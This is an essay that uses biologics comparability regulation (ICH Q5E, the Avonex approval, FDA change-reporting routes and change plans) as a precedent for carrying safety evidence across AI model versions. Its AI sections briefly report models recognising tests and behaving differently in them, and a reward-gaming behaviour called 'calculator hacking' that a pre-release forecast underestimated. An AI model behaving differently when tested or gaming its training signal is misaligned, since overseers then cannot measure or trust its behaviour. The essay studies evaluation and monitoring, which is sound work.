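# Biologics comparability as a precedent for carrying safety evidence across AI model versions

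## Why a new version puts old safety evidence in question

Comparability is a principle of drug regulation that lets the manufacturer of a biological drug change how it makes the drug without repeating the clinical trials, if measurements show that the new product is highly similar to the old one. Regulators have relied on the principle for decades, and the guideline that governs it, ICH Q5E, came into operation in Europe in June 2005. Developers of AI models face a similar problem more often. A company releases a model, learns from months of use what the model does wrong, and by then has often released another. It is unclear how much of what the company learned still applies to the new model.

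Harm takes time to show, even in products that regulators watch closely. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, examined the 83 monoclonal antibodies (engineered immune proteins) on the US market in March 2020. Thirty-four had received a safety warning after approval, the first after a median of 1.56 years. Nineteen black box warnings, the most serious kind, also came after approval. One, for the multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease drug natalizumab, warned of a dangerous brain infection that no earlier label had mentioned. The study left out three antibodies that had already left the market for safety reasons, so it probably understates the problem. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found a similar pattern in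 cancer drugs approved early on provisional evidence. Of the 52 drugs, 36 had safety actions, the first after a median of 2.2 years.

### Biologics and the cost of starting again

A biologic is a drug made by living cells, usually a protein, and its molecules are large and vary slightly within and between batches. Insulin, one of the simplest biologics, weighs 5,808 daltons and an antibody about 150,000, according to *Biosimilars in the EU*, a guide for doctors from the European Medicines Agency and European Commission. The cells assemble the same chain of amino acids each time, but they attach sugars to it in patterns that differ from molecule to molecule. Those patterns change with the nutrients, acidity and temperature in the tank where the cells grow.

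Some of these differences matter to patients. For example, the body clears an antibody faster when the antibody carries more of certain sugars. A change in the protein can also affect immunogenicity, a drug's tendency to provoke an immune response against itself. The patient's own antibodies may then neutralise the drug, and in rare cases the reaction is life-threatening. Doctors may discover the rarest reactions only after following many patients for a long time.

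No laboratory can describe a biologic completely, so the product is defined partly by how it is made. *Frequently Asked Questions About Therapeutic Biological Products*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that biologics are "often defined by their manufacturing processes". It adds that standard chemical tests could miss a manufacturing change that profoundly alters a drug's safety.

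Manufacturers still change their processes, to raise output, replace a supplier or make the product keep longer. The arthritis drug Humira is a good example because its maker, AbbVie, published the record. *Consistency of quality attributes for the glycosylated monoclonal antibody Humira® (adalimumab)* (Tebbey, Varga and colleagues, 2015), written entirely by AbbVie employees, reports that about 70 trials had tested the drug in more than 23,000 patients. It also lists 21 variations that went through the European regulator between December 2003 and September 2013. Several only tightened a specification or extended a shelf life, but twelve are listed as changes to the manufacturing process, including moves to new sites and much larger tanks.

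If the regulator had demanded a new trial for each of those twelve, running them one after another would have taken the whole decade. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports a median length of 10 months for the trials that supported accelerated drug approvals in the United States. Each trial would also probably have missed rare harms. The median number of patients studied for each approved use was 164, and a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand has only about a 15% chance of appearing even once in a group of that size.

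Trials are also a poor way to compare two nearly identical products, because patients vary so much. The European Medicines Agency and the European Commission say that laboratory comparison is much more sensitive than a trial to small differences between a biologic and a biosimilar, which is a near-copy made by another company. So when a manufacturer changes its process, regulators first ask for a comparability exercise, a set of studies that test whether the new product is highly similar to the old one, with no adverse effect on safety or efficacy. If doubt remains, the manufacturer may have to run a bridging study, a limited non-clinical or clinical study that allows the existing data on the old product to be applied to the new one.

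### What use reveals about an AI model

In AI, a model version corresponds to the product. It consists of one fixed set of model weights (the numbers set in training) and the system prompt, safeguards and serving set-up used with them. Post-deployment evidence is what people learn from real use of that version, including incident reports, monitored conversations, measured harm rates, and exposure (how many people used the model and for what).

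Some of this evidence comes from the public. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that anyone who has a bad experience with a system should be able to report it, and that an evaluator should pool the reports over time. Developers can also search their own records, which can reveal faults that nobody had thought to list. OpenAI, for example, uses AI judges to find places in past ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood worsened, and then to assess whether the model caused it.

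Tests before release are poor at showing how a new version's behaviour will differ from the old one's, and worse at estimating how often a fault will occur. The best evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff of about 1.3 million conversations with four successive releases in the GPT-5 series. Among other methods, they examined a standard safety test built from prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. For behaviours whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the test correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. They attribute the weakness of conventional tests to narrow coverage, deliberately unrepresentative prompts, and the ability of some models to recognise a test and behave differently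 in it.

Their own method did better, scoring 92% on the same comparison. It takes real conversations with the old model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. But it badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training signal that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to a mismatch between the simulated and real environments. A rate of 35 in 100,000 is also easy to miss, because a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no cases about 70% of the time.

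Rerunning old conversations cannot show anything that depends on what people do next. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists inputs that shift over time, users who adapt to the system's output, and uses that nobody intended. Consequences outside the conversation are even harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

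All of this evidence goes out of date quickly. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out over about eight months, between August 2025 and March 2026, whereas the typical first warning for an antibody took more than eighteen months. The comparison is a little unfair, since a popular chatbot gathers exposure much faster than a drug does and a common fault may come to light within days. But having more users does not make harms appear sooner if they build up slowly in a person, or if someone has to notice them, trace them to the model and report them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) sensibly recommends that developers use what monitoring reveals to guide the next version, but the better they do this, the more that version differs from the one they monitored.

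### The inference in four steps

Carrying evidence over means treating safety evidence about a reference version, the earlier product or model on which people gathered it, as evidence about its successor. A shared name is not a reason to do so. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that neither product names nor version families establish continuity, and that a result for one build of a model does not reach a later build by itself. Something has to connect the two. In the case of biologics the connection is an argument with four steps:

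1. Doctors and regulators know the outcomes of the old version in patients.
2. Certain measured attributes predict those outcomes.
3. The new version matches the old one on those attributes.
4. So the old outcomes are evidence about the new version.

A drug's quality attributes are measurable properties, such as purity, potency or sugar pattern, chosen because they help indicate its quality. For a model, the equivalents would be measured behaviours, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests or deceives users about what it has done.

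The second step carries the argument. A little probability shows why. Let $Y$ be some harm, $A$ the measured attributes, $v_0$ the reference version and $v_1$ the new one. The chance of harm from the new version is then

$$P(Y \mid v_1) = \sum_a P(Y \mid A=a, v_1)\,P(A=a \mid v_1).$$

Step three shows that the last factor, the distribution of attributes, is much the same in the new version as in the old. For the two risks to be equal, a given set of attributes must also carry the same risk in both versions, or $P(Y \mid A=a, v_1) = P(Y \mid A=a, v_0)$. In other words, once we know the attributes, knowing the version should not change our estimate of the risk. If the new version can cause harm by a route that the attributes do not reflect, the conclusion may be false even if the match in step three is perfect.

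Reynolds gives an example with the same structure. Suppose that lawyers who review AI-written drafts catch 90% of the defects, averaged across several systems. That figure is too high for the best system if it errs mostly by leaving out relevant cases, while the weaker ones invent cases that any reviewer would spot. This is true even though "defect" means the same thing throughout and both original measurements were sound.

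Drug regulators know that they depend on this step. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), the European text of ICH Q5E, requires that the products be highly similar and that "existing knowledge is sufficiently predictive". Much of that knowledge exists for biologics. Biologists know that a protein's amino acid sequence and folding largely determine its activity, and they can measure both. But that knowledge has gaps even for a drug as well studied as Humira. Tebbey and colleagues concede that nobody can yet link many of an antibody's individual structural features to clinical outcomes. Tightly controlled manufacturing may even make the gaps harder to close. Over more than a decade, Humira's binding to its target stayed within 7 percentage points of the reference standard, which is good for patients but leaves researchers little variation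 to study.

The case is weaker for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, which means that step two fails for the most familiar attributes. Heavy use does not make up for this. A million conversations with one version can firmly establish step one, but step two depends on whether the link between attributes and harm holds from one version to another. For that question, the million conversations count as a single observation because, as Reynolds notes, multiple outputs from one build are not multiple systems.

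One simple forecast is that the new version will misbehave as often as the old. Williams and colleagues used this as a baseline for GPT-5.4, and across 20 kinds of misbehaviour their simulation did not beat it overall, because many rates had barely changed. The simulation gave the closer estimate for only 3 of the 9 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but for 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by more. The old rates were therefore a good guide to the behaviours that had stayed the same, but nobody could identify those behaviours from the old rates alone.

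### Five kinds of model change

How much there is to prove presumably depends on what the developer changed. From the smallest intervention to the largest, the changes are these:

1. A serving or hardware change. The weights stay as they were, and the developer alters the software or the chips that run them.
2. Numerical compression of the weights. The developer stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model needs less memory and runs more cheaply.
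3. A new system prompt or safeguard. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before a user's first message; a safeguard might be a filter that blocks certain requests.
4. Further post-training. The developer starts from the existing weights and trains them more, for instance on examples of good answers or on graded attempts at a task.
5. A newly pre-trained model. The developer repeats the first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text, and obtains a new set of weights.

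This order reflects how much of the version the developer replaces, which may not match how much its behaviour changes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an account of testing customer-service agents, describes a serving configuration that lacked a tool-call parser, the component that turns the model's text into a request to another program. This was a change of the smallest kind, but it left the agent unable to use its tools properly, and the developers found the fault only because they ran simulated conversations before customers used the agent. Changes to the system prompt are also easy to overlook because they can happen while the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one release than between releases, but they could not say why, partly because of updates to the system prompt.

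Comparability gives biologics manufacturers a disciplined way to argue from measured similarity to expected safety. The counterpart for AI would be behavioural equivalence, a demonstration that two model versions differ by less than an equivalence margin on specified behaviours and inputs. The margin is the largest difference judged, before testing, not to matter. The question is whether such a demonstration could ever justify carrying safety evidence over from a deployed model to the next version, and if so, for which of the five kinds of change and which harms.

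## How ICH Q5E lets clinical evidence survive a process change

FDA once defined a biologic by its manufacturing process, including the equipment and even the building, and sometimes asked for new clinical trials when a company changed any of these. By April 1996, laboratory methods had improved, and the agency issued more flexible guidance, *Demonstration of Comparability of Human Biological Products, Including Therapeutic Biotechnology-derived Products*. Under this guidance, a manufacturer that could show its old and new products were comparable would generally not have to run further trials.

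FDA did this by reinterpreting an existing rule that required companies to submit laboratory and clinical data showing that "the manufactured product" was safe, pure and potent. Under the new interpretation, those data could include trials of a precursor product, made before a manufacturing change, if the company could show that the two products were comparable.

To show this, a company had to analyse the old and new products side by side, but FDA set no numerical threshold. It warned that the size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance, since a minor alteration can substantially change a drug's effect on the body and a major one may not change it at all. Even when chemical tests found no difference, FDA might ask for animal studies of how the body absorbs and clears the drug.

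### Avonex, the first drug approved this way

On 17 May 1996, three weeks after publishing the guidance, FDA approved Avonex, a form of interferon beta-1a for multiple sclerosis. Robertson (1996), the federal judge who reviewed that decision, recounts the history in *Berlex Laboratories, Inc. v. Food and Drug Admin*. A joint venture half owned by the American company Biogen had made an interferon called BG9015 in Germany and commissioned a clinical trial of it, which began in 1990. The venture collapsed in 1993 and production stopped, but the researchers had enough of the drug to finish the trial in 1994.

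According to the European Medicines Agency's published assessment of Avonex, *Scientific Discussion* (2005), disability worsened and stayed worse in 24 of the 158 patients who took BG9015, compared with 36 of the 143 who took a placebo. The trial gave Biogen good evidence for BG9015, which was no longer in production.

Biogen had meanwhile been producing similar interferons in Massachusetts. It first asked FDA to apply the BG9015 trial to one of them, BG9216, but FDA found that the two were not comparable and declined to consider the data. Biogen then developed another cell line, whose interferon became Avonex. FDA accepted Avonex as comparable after extensive laboratory analyses and a study of how the human body handles the drug, and it accepted the BG9015 trial in place of a new one. FDA had never before approved a biologic without full clinical trials of the actual product.

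The approval threatened Berlex, which sold a rival interferon called Betaseron. BioWorld, a trade publication, put Betaseron's American sales at more than $300 million a year. Berlex sued the day after FDA issued the guidance, and complained that the drug FDA was about to approve had never been tested in patients with multiple sclerosis. Biogen replied that more than 300 patients had taken it in an extension study.

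Robertson ruled for FDA in October 1996. He found that neither the statute nor the regulations required a company to have run its clinical study on the same product it wanted to sell, and that FDA's reading of them was reasonable. He also held that FDA did not have to seek public comment before issuing the guidance, because the guidance only interpreted an existing rule. He did not redo the scientific comparison. He wrote that the record amply supported FDA's conclusion and that a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's on such a question. The case therefore established that FDA may carry evidence over from one product to another, but it is weak evidence that the inference was scientifically sound for Avonex.

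The European assessment is more useful on that point because the assessors treated efficacy and immune reactions separately. Biogen had made Avonex and BG9015 in the same type of hamster cell, but with different carrier DNA, different cell banks, and slightly different culture and purification steps. Although nobody knew exactly how interferon helps in multiple sclerosis, the assessors decided that laboratory tests of its effect on cells were "plausibly predictive" of its effect on patients, since interferon works by binding to a receptor and setting off events inside the cell. They therefore accepted the BG9015 trial as evidence that Avonex works.

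They knew this was a judgement. Elsewhere in the assessment, they point out that an interferon's antiviral activity, which is easy to measure, does not necessarily predict its benefit in multiple sclerosis: interferon gamma is also antiviral, but it makes the symptoms worse. Biogen later supplied more direct evidence from a trial of Avonex itself in 383 people who had just had a first attack. Avonex reduced their risk of developing definite multiple sclerosis by 44%.

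The assessors would not carry over the evidence on immune reactions. They said the two products could not be considered equivalent in this respect, and asked Biogen for data from patients who had taken Avonex. The products did turn out to differ. *Long-Term Consequences of High Titer Neutralizing Antibodies to Interferon-β in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that about 24% of patients on BG9015 had developed antibodies that neutralise interferon and can reduce the drug's benefit. For Avonex, FDA later approved a label that put the rate at 5% (13 of 261 patients), according to the Pink Sheet's *Avonex label change*.

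In written answers to questions about proposed legislation on copies of biologics, Biogen (2008) says that it and the regulators learned of the improvement only from an 18-month study in patients. It attributes the original antibodies to unknown structural properties of BG9015. Biogen wanted Congress to require trials of any copy of its products, so it had a commercial reason to stress the limits of laboratory testing. But the European assessors had reached the same view of the antibodies twelve years earlier.

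The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears because the two percentages come from different studies. Biogen retested samples from the old trial with a newer assay, and around 22% of patients still had high levels of neutralising antibodies, so a change of assay probably does not explain the gap. But the rate for Avonex itself varied between sources, from 8% in the European label to less than 2% in the trial in patients after a first attack.

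The laboratory comparison of the two products was enough to carry over the efficacy evidence, but it would have given the wrong answer about antibodies. The error happened to favour patients, though nothing in the laboratory data guaranteed that.

### Which changes Q5E covers

Q5E turned this practice into an international standard. ICH then stood for the International Conference on Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on common guidelines. The European regulator's scientific committee approved Q5E in December 2004, and FDA published the American edition as *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

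The guideline applies only where three conditions hold together:

1. The product is a protein, a polypeptide (a shorter chain of amino acids) or something derived from one, and it comes from cells grown in culture. The manufacturer can purify it to a high degree and characterise it with suitable tests.
2. A single manufacturer makes the change and can directly compare results from the old and new products. A contractor working for that manufacturer counts as part of it.
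3. The change takes place during development or after a regulator has authorised the product.

The requirement for a single manufacturer matters because a company that has made a drug for years has stored samples, batch records and a history of earlier changes, and it knows which steps in the process tend to go wrong. Biogen argues that only the original developer would have had the data and material needed to compare Avonex with BG9015. A company that copies someone else's drug lacks these, which is one reason biosimilars go through a different procedure.

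Avonex would have been a borderline case, because Robertson described BG9015 as another company's product, whereas Biogen, which had owned half of the venture, regarded both versions as its own. Biogen's access to the old material and records presumably mattered most, regardless of who had owned the factory.

Within this scope, Q5E requires the products to be highly similar, though not identical, and the manufacturer's knowledge to be sufficiently predictive of how any differences would affect patients. The two requirements partly compensate for each other, because the manufacturer has little need to know what a difference in an attribute would do to a patient unless that attribute has changed. The European Medicines Agency text suggests adding animal or human studies where an attribute has changed and nobody has established how it relates to safety and efficacy.

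### How the manufacturer makes the comparison

A manufacturer first works out all the ways the change might plausibly affect the product, then uses this analysis to choose its tests and set criteria for what counts as highly similar. It then tests the old and new products against those criteria. Q5E contains no universal margins, and how strict the criteria should be depends on the product. But setting them beforehand makes it harder for the manufacturer to see a difference and then decide that it is acceptable.

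The tests should maximize the manufacturer's chance of finding a relevant difference. They cover the protein's structure and folding, its biological activity, its purity, and the nature of any impurities. For an antibody, they also cover how it binds to its target. If a drug acts in several ways, the manufacturer should consider testing each one.

When one method is not enough to assess an attribute, Q5E recommends using methods that rest on different physical, chemical or biological principles. To measure molecular weight, for example, one instrument may turn the molecules into charged particles and weigh them, while another sorts them by size as they flow through a column. Some clumps of protein fall apart in the first instrument but survive in the second. If each of two methods had a 20% chance of missing a difference, and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the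 time, but two methods with the same blind spot could both miss it every time.

Tests that worked for the old product may not work for the new one. The cells that make a biologic also produce other proteins, and manufacturers measure the traces that end up in the drug. A new process may leave behind a different mixture of these proteins, and the result could look reassuring only because the existing test misses some of them. The manufacturer is therefore expected to check that each test still suits its purpose, and to develop new ones if, for instance, it has introduced a new raw material or altered a purification step.

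Biological tests can reveal a change in folding that structural methods miss, because a misfolded protein often does not work. But their results vary a lot between runs, which can hide a real difference. If neither kind of test can confirm that the folding is intact, an animal or clinical study may be necessary.

Q5E generally treats release specifications, the tests and limits that every batch has to meet before sale, as inadequate on their own for showing comparability. Manufacturers choose these tests to confirm routine quality, and they measure only some of the product's attributes. The limits can also be wide. If the limit for an impurity is 10% and batches have contained 4 to 6% for years, a new batch at 9% passes even though something has clearly changed. Under Q5E, a result like this may call for further study. The manufacturer also should not widen a limit to let the new product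 pass unless it can justify doing so.

Some differences between the old and new products appear only over time. A new process might leave behind a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme, too little for any direct test to detect, that slowly degrades the drug in storage. Q5E also describes how metal ions could leak from the container and activate an enzyme that caused no trouble in the old product. Manufacturers therefore store some of the new product under normal conditions and expose other samples to heat or other stress, which speeds up degradation and can show whether the two products break down in the same way.

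Under Q5E, the manufacturer should also show that the new process controls quality at least as well as the old one, and test the product at whichever stage is most likely to reveal a change. For an approved drug, it generally needs to test enough batches made at full commercial scale to show that the process performs consistently. It should also review earlier changes, in case several small changes have added up to a large one.

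How thorough the comparison must be depends partly on when the change is made. A change made before any animal studies rarely raises the question of comparability, since the manufacturer will test the new product anyway. A change made late in development, when no further trials are planned, calls for a comparison as thorough as one for a drug already on the market, because the new product will reach patients without being tested in a trial.

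### The five possible outcomes

After the manufacturer compares the quality attributes, Q5E distinguishes five situations, which differ in what the manufacturer has found and what it can still learn from laboratory tests.

1. The products are highly similar, and the manufacturer foresees no harm. It can treat them as comparable without animal or human studies.
2. The products appear highly similar, but the tests are not good enough to detect differences that might matter. The manufacturer should consider further laboratory tests, or animal or human studies.
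3. The products appear highly similar despite some differences, and the manufacturer can justify, from its experience and other relevant data, why those differences should do no harm. It can treat the products as comparable.
4. The products appear highly similar despite some differences, but the manufacturer cannot rule out that those differences will do harm. It should consider animal or human studies, because more laboratory data are unlikely to help.
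5. The differences are so large that the products are not highly similar. They are not comparable, and Q5E does not discuss what should happen next.

Outcomes 2 and 4 have different remedies because the manufacturer is missing different knowledge in each. In outcome 2 it does not know the product well enough, which a better instrument might fix. In outcome 4 it may know exactly how the product has changed but not how the change will affect a patient, and measuring the product more precisely will not resolve that. In the notation of the previous section, the manufacturer is uncertain about $P(A=a \mid v_1)$ in outcome 2 and about $P(Y \mid A=a, v_1)$ in outcome 4.

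Outcome 3 leaves the most room for argument because the manufacturer has found a difference and asks the regulator to accept its explanation of why the difference is harmless. The manufacturer has a strong case if it gave patients batches with the same feature in an earlier trial and monitored those patients closely, but a much weaker one if it can only say that similar products have had no problems. Under Q5E, the manufacturer should assess a change in the context of its own product and process.

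### When a bridging study is needed

Q5E leaves the size and design of a bridging study to case-by-case judgment, but several features of a drug make such a study more likely.

An unknown mechanism is one of them. If scientists understand how a drug works, they can test the relevant functions directly. Otherwise, the manufacturer may measure the wrong functions with great accuracy. In *Follow-on Protein Products*, her testimony to Congress as FDA's chief medical officer, Woodcock (2007) contrasts drugs whose main action is poorly understood with human growth hormone, which replaces a substance that the patient lacks and has well-understood effects. For the poorly understood drugs, she says, even very extensive laboratory comparisons may not justify broad reliance on the earlier evidence. She was discussing copies made by other companies, where the uncertainty is greater, but her point about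 mechanism also applies to a manufacturer's own changes.

Immunogenicity is even harder to predict. Woodcock calls the ability to do so, particularly for complex proteins, "extremely limited", and concludes that a new product will ordinarily need some clinical assessment. The risk depends on how patients take the drug as well as on the molecule. Under Q5E, the manufacturer should consider that long-term treatment may carry a higher risk than short-term treatment, and that injection under the skin may provoke antibodies more often than injection into a vein. A drug that resembles one of the body's own proteins deserves particular care, since antibodies against the drug might also attack the natural protein.

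The width of the safe dose range matters too. Suppose a change in a protein makes the body clear it faster, so its average level in the blood falls by 10%. This might make no difference for a drug that works equally well over a tenfold range of doses. If the range is narrow, the same fall could leave some patients without effective treatment, and a 10% rise could poison others. Because the consequences can vary between groups of patients, Q5E suggests that the manufacturer may need to consider each approved use separately.

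A bridging study can still be much smaller than the original trial. Biogen later developed a way to make interferon beta-1a without fetal bovine serum, a supplement from calves' blood that had been used to grow the cells. *Demonstrate the Bioequivalence of Interferon Beta-1a (INFB) Manufactured by Two Different Processes* enrolled 110 people to compare how the body handles and responds to the old and new versions. The trial of BG9015 had enrolled 301 patients and followed them, some for two years or more, to see whether their disability progressed.

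The saving is possible because a bridging study only has to show that the new product gives the body much the same exposure to interferon, not show again that interferon works. It therefore covers only the outcomes that exposure can predict. Antibodies to Avonex took about a year of treatment to plateau, so a study of blood levels would have to test for antibodies too, and run for at least that long, to provide much evidence about them.

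### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A company makes an antibody in a 2,000-litre tank and wants to move to a 10,000-litre one. Cells in a larger tank may receive oxygen and nutrients less evenly, so the company is most concerned about a sugar pattern rich in mannose (a simple sugar), which speeds the antibody's removal from the body.

In recent years about 5% of the antibody molecules have had this pattern, with batches ranging from 4 to 6%. The limit for release is 10%. Before making any of the new product, the company decides to count batches between 3 and 7% as highly similar on this attribute. It also sets criteria for purity, binding, folding and the other properties it will measure.

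Suppose first that the new batches average 5.5% and meet every other criterion, and that the two products age the same way. This is outcome 1. The sugar pattern has shifted slightly but remains well within the range chosen in advance, and the company can carry over its clinical evidence without testing the new product in people.

Suppose instead that the average is again 5.5%, but the company realises that its test adds together two mannose-rich forms, one of which disappears from the blood much faster than the other. A change in their proportions would not show up in the total, so this is outcome 2. The sensible next step is to use a method that separates the two forms. If their proportions are unchanged, the company may need nothing more.

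Now suppose that the average rises to 9%. Every batch passes the release test, but the company has missed its own criterion and has to explain why the shift is harmless. It separates the mannose-rich molecules from the rest and tests each group, as FDA had suggested in 1996 for changes that alter the balance between forms of a drug. It finds that mannose-rich molecules are just as active but give only half the exposure, because the body removes them sooner. If $p$ is the mannose-rich share, average exposure relative to an antibody with no such molecules is

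$$E(p) = (1-p) + 0.5p = 1 - 0.5p.$$

This gives 0.975 for the old product and 0.955 for the new one, a fall of about 2%. The company also has records showing that some batches in its original clinical trials contained up to 10% of the mannose-rich form, and that patients who received them did as well as other patients. The company can reasonably claim outcome 3. The calculation alone would be less convincing, because it covers only exposure, not immune reactions.

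Suppose instead that the company had no such records and every batch in its trials had contained 6% or less. Suppose also that the drug has a narrow dose range and patients inject it under the skin for years. The measured shift is the same, but the company is now in outcome 4. Measuring the sugars again would only confirm that the share is 9%. The company needs to give people both versions and compare the resulting blood levels of the drug, and probably to follow patients long enough to see whether more of them develop antibodies.

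Finally, suppose the share reaches 40% and the antibody also binds less strongly to its target. Exposure falls by about 18%, not counting any effect of the weaker binding. The products are no longer highly similar, which is outcome 5, and Q5E gives the company no way to carry over the old evidence. The company could adjust conditions in the larger tank and try again, or discuss with the regulator what new evidence the changed antibody would need.

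The new batches were the same in both cases, so the company moved from outcome 3 to outcome 4 because of the evidence it already held about the old product. For this reason, Q5E recommends that manufacturers thoroughly characterise the material used in their main clinical trials. A company that doesn't do this when it runs a trial may be unable to use the results years later.

### Why a better product may not be comparable

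A footnote to Q5E covers changes that improve a drug. The European Medicines Agency text calls improvement "always desirable and encouraged". But if the results suggest a significant gain in safety or efficacy, the old and new products may not be comparable. The change may still be acceptable, and Q5E advises the manufacturer to consult the regulator.

It makes sense for an improvement to count against comparability if the question is whether the old evidence describes the new product, rather than whether the new product is good enough. For instance, a purer drug might be more potent, so the dose from the old trials could be too high. A large improvement in one outcome also shows that the change affects patients, which is a reason to check the other outcomes.

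Fewer patients developed neutralising antibodies to Avonex than to BG9015. This was desirable, but it also meant that more patients would remain exposed to active interferon during long treatment, so the side effects recorded with BG9015 could have understated those of Avonex. Early safety data gave no sign of this, and the European Medicines Agency took some assurance from them that the safety profile had not changed. But it authorised the drug only under exceptional circumstances, and required further studies and a yearly review of its benefits and risks. FDA also required studies lasting two and three years after approval, according to Biogen.

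## Change categories and change plans agreed in advance

Q5E covers how a manufacturer compares the old and new versions of a biologic, but not whether the manufacturer may sell the new version at once or must first wait for a regulator to agree. In the United States, federal regulation 21 CFR 601.12 governs that decision. An FDA rule in force since June 2004 requires manufacturers to assess how any manufacturing change affects the product's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency, as these relate to safety or effectiveness. How soon the manufacturer must tell FDA about a change depends on how much harm the change could do.

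### Four ways to report a change

A column in Bioprocess Online (2021) explains that the regulation sorts changes by whether their potential to harm the product is substantial, moderate or minimal. Moderate changes have two routes and the others have one each, which makes four in all. For substantial and moderate changes, the manufacturer files a supplement, an addition to its approved application.

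| Route | Potential for harm | When the manufacturer may distribute the new product | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | After FDA approves the supplement | A switch to a different cell line |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, unless FDA objects | New equipment of a similar but not identical design, with the process otherwise unchanged |
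| Immediate notice | Moderate | As soon as FDA receives the supplement | A change that the manufacturer has validated under a protocol FDA approved earlier |
| Annual report | Minimal | Straight away | A longer shelf life, based on full data from production batches and an approved protocol |

Avonex supports the first example, because its new cell line came with a much lower rate of neutralising antibodies that the laboratory tests had not predicted. FDA may learn of a minor change long after patients have received the product. The copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile gives the manufacturer until 60 days after each anniversary of the product's approval to file the report, so a change made just after one anniversary could go unreported for about 14 months. For moderate changes, FDA can disapprove the supplement after sales have begun, and may then order the manufacturer to stop distributing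 the product.

This system depends on predicting which kinds of change are dangerous. FDA has decades of supplements to learn from, and the regulation lets it use that experience to move familiar types of change to a faster route. Nobody has a similar record for AI models. A developer who sorted changes by size would probably have left the missing tool-call parser for the annual report, though it made a customer-service agent unable to use its tools properly.

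### Approving the tests before the change

A manufacturer that expects to make a certain change can ask FDA to approve the tests in advance. It submits a comparability protocol, which FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) defines as a "comprehensive, prospectively written plan" for assessing a change's effect on the product. FDA's *Changes to an Approved Application* (1997) already had a section on these protocols.

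The manufacturer first submits a protocol describing the change, the tests it will run and the limits the results must meet. FDA reviews the protocol as a supplement that needs prior approval. Later, the manufacturer makes the change and runs the tests. If the results fall within the limits, it can usually report the change through a less demanding route than the change would otherwise require. If they don't, it must use the ordinary reporting categories.

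In the previous section's invented example, an antibody maker wanted to move to a 10,000-litre tank and decided that a mannose-rich share between 3 and 7% would count as highly similar. Under Q5E alone, the company sets that range itself and can still argue afterwards that a result of 9% is harmless. Under a comparability protocol, FDA also agrees to the range in advance. A result of 5.5% would meet that criterion, but 9% would take the change outside the protocol, however good the company's explanation. The protocol therefore works well for Q5E's outcome 1, where the products match, and poorly for outcome 3, where someone has to judge whether a difference matters.

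Agreeing on a protocol's tests early gives a second group of experts a chance to notice an omission before the company has spent money on the new tank, but it cannot guarantee that the tests cover every attribute that matters to patients.

Companies that sell a drug in many countries have another reason to want such agreements. Getting even a simple change approved around the world can take more than five years, according to *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management* from ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers. During that time a manufacturer may have to make the old version for some markets and the new one for others. ICH tried to reduce the delay with Q12, a guideline on managing changes after approval. ICH's regulatory members adopted it in November 2019, according to the document history in *Technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product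 lifecycle management* (ICH, 2019).

Q12 includes an international version of the comparability protocol, called the post-approval change management protocol. Lachman Consultants' *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2018), written while Q12 was still a draft, treats the two as the same. It also warns that each authority may keep its own requirements for a given type of change, so a shared format does not guarantee the same decision from every regulator.

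### FDA's change plans for AI-enabled devices

The nearest counterpart for AI already in force is FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a plan for changes it intends to make later. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

FDA described the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4). The section covers devices whether or not they use AI. It requires the device to be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes the planned changes, so a company cannot win approval for a deficient device by promising to fix it in an update.

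FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI. It is guidance, so it does not bind manufacturers as the statute does. FDA reissued it under the same title in August 2025 and kept the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also contains a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide when a change still needs a new submission.

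In the first part of a plan, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change it intends to make, the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. It also states how often it will release updates, whether software or staff will implement them, and whether every device will receive the same update. FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test.

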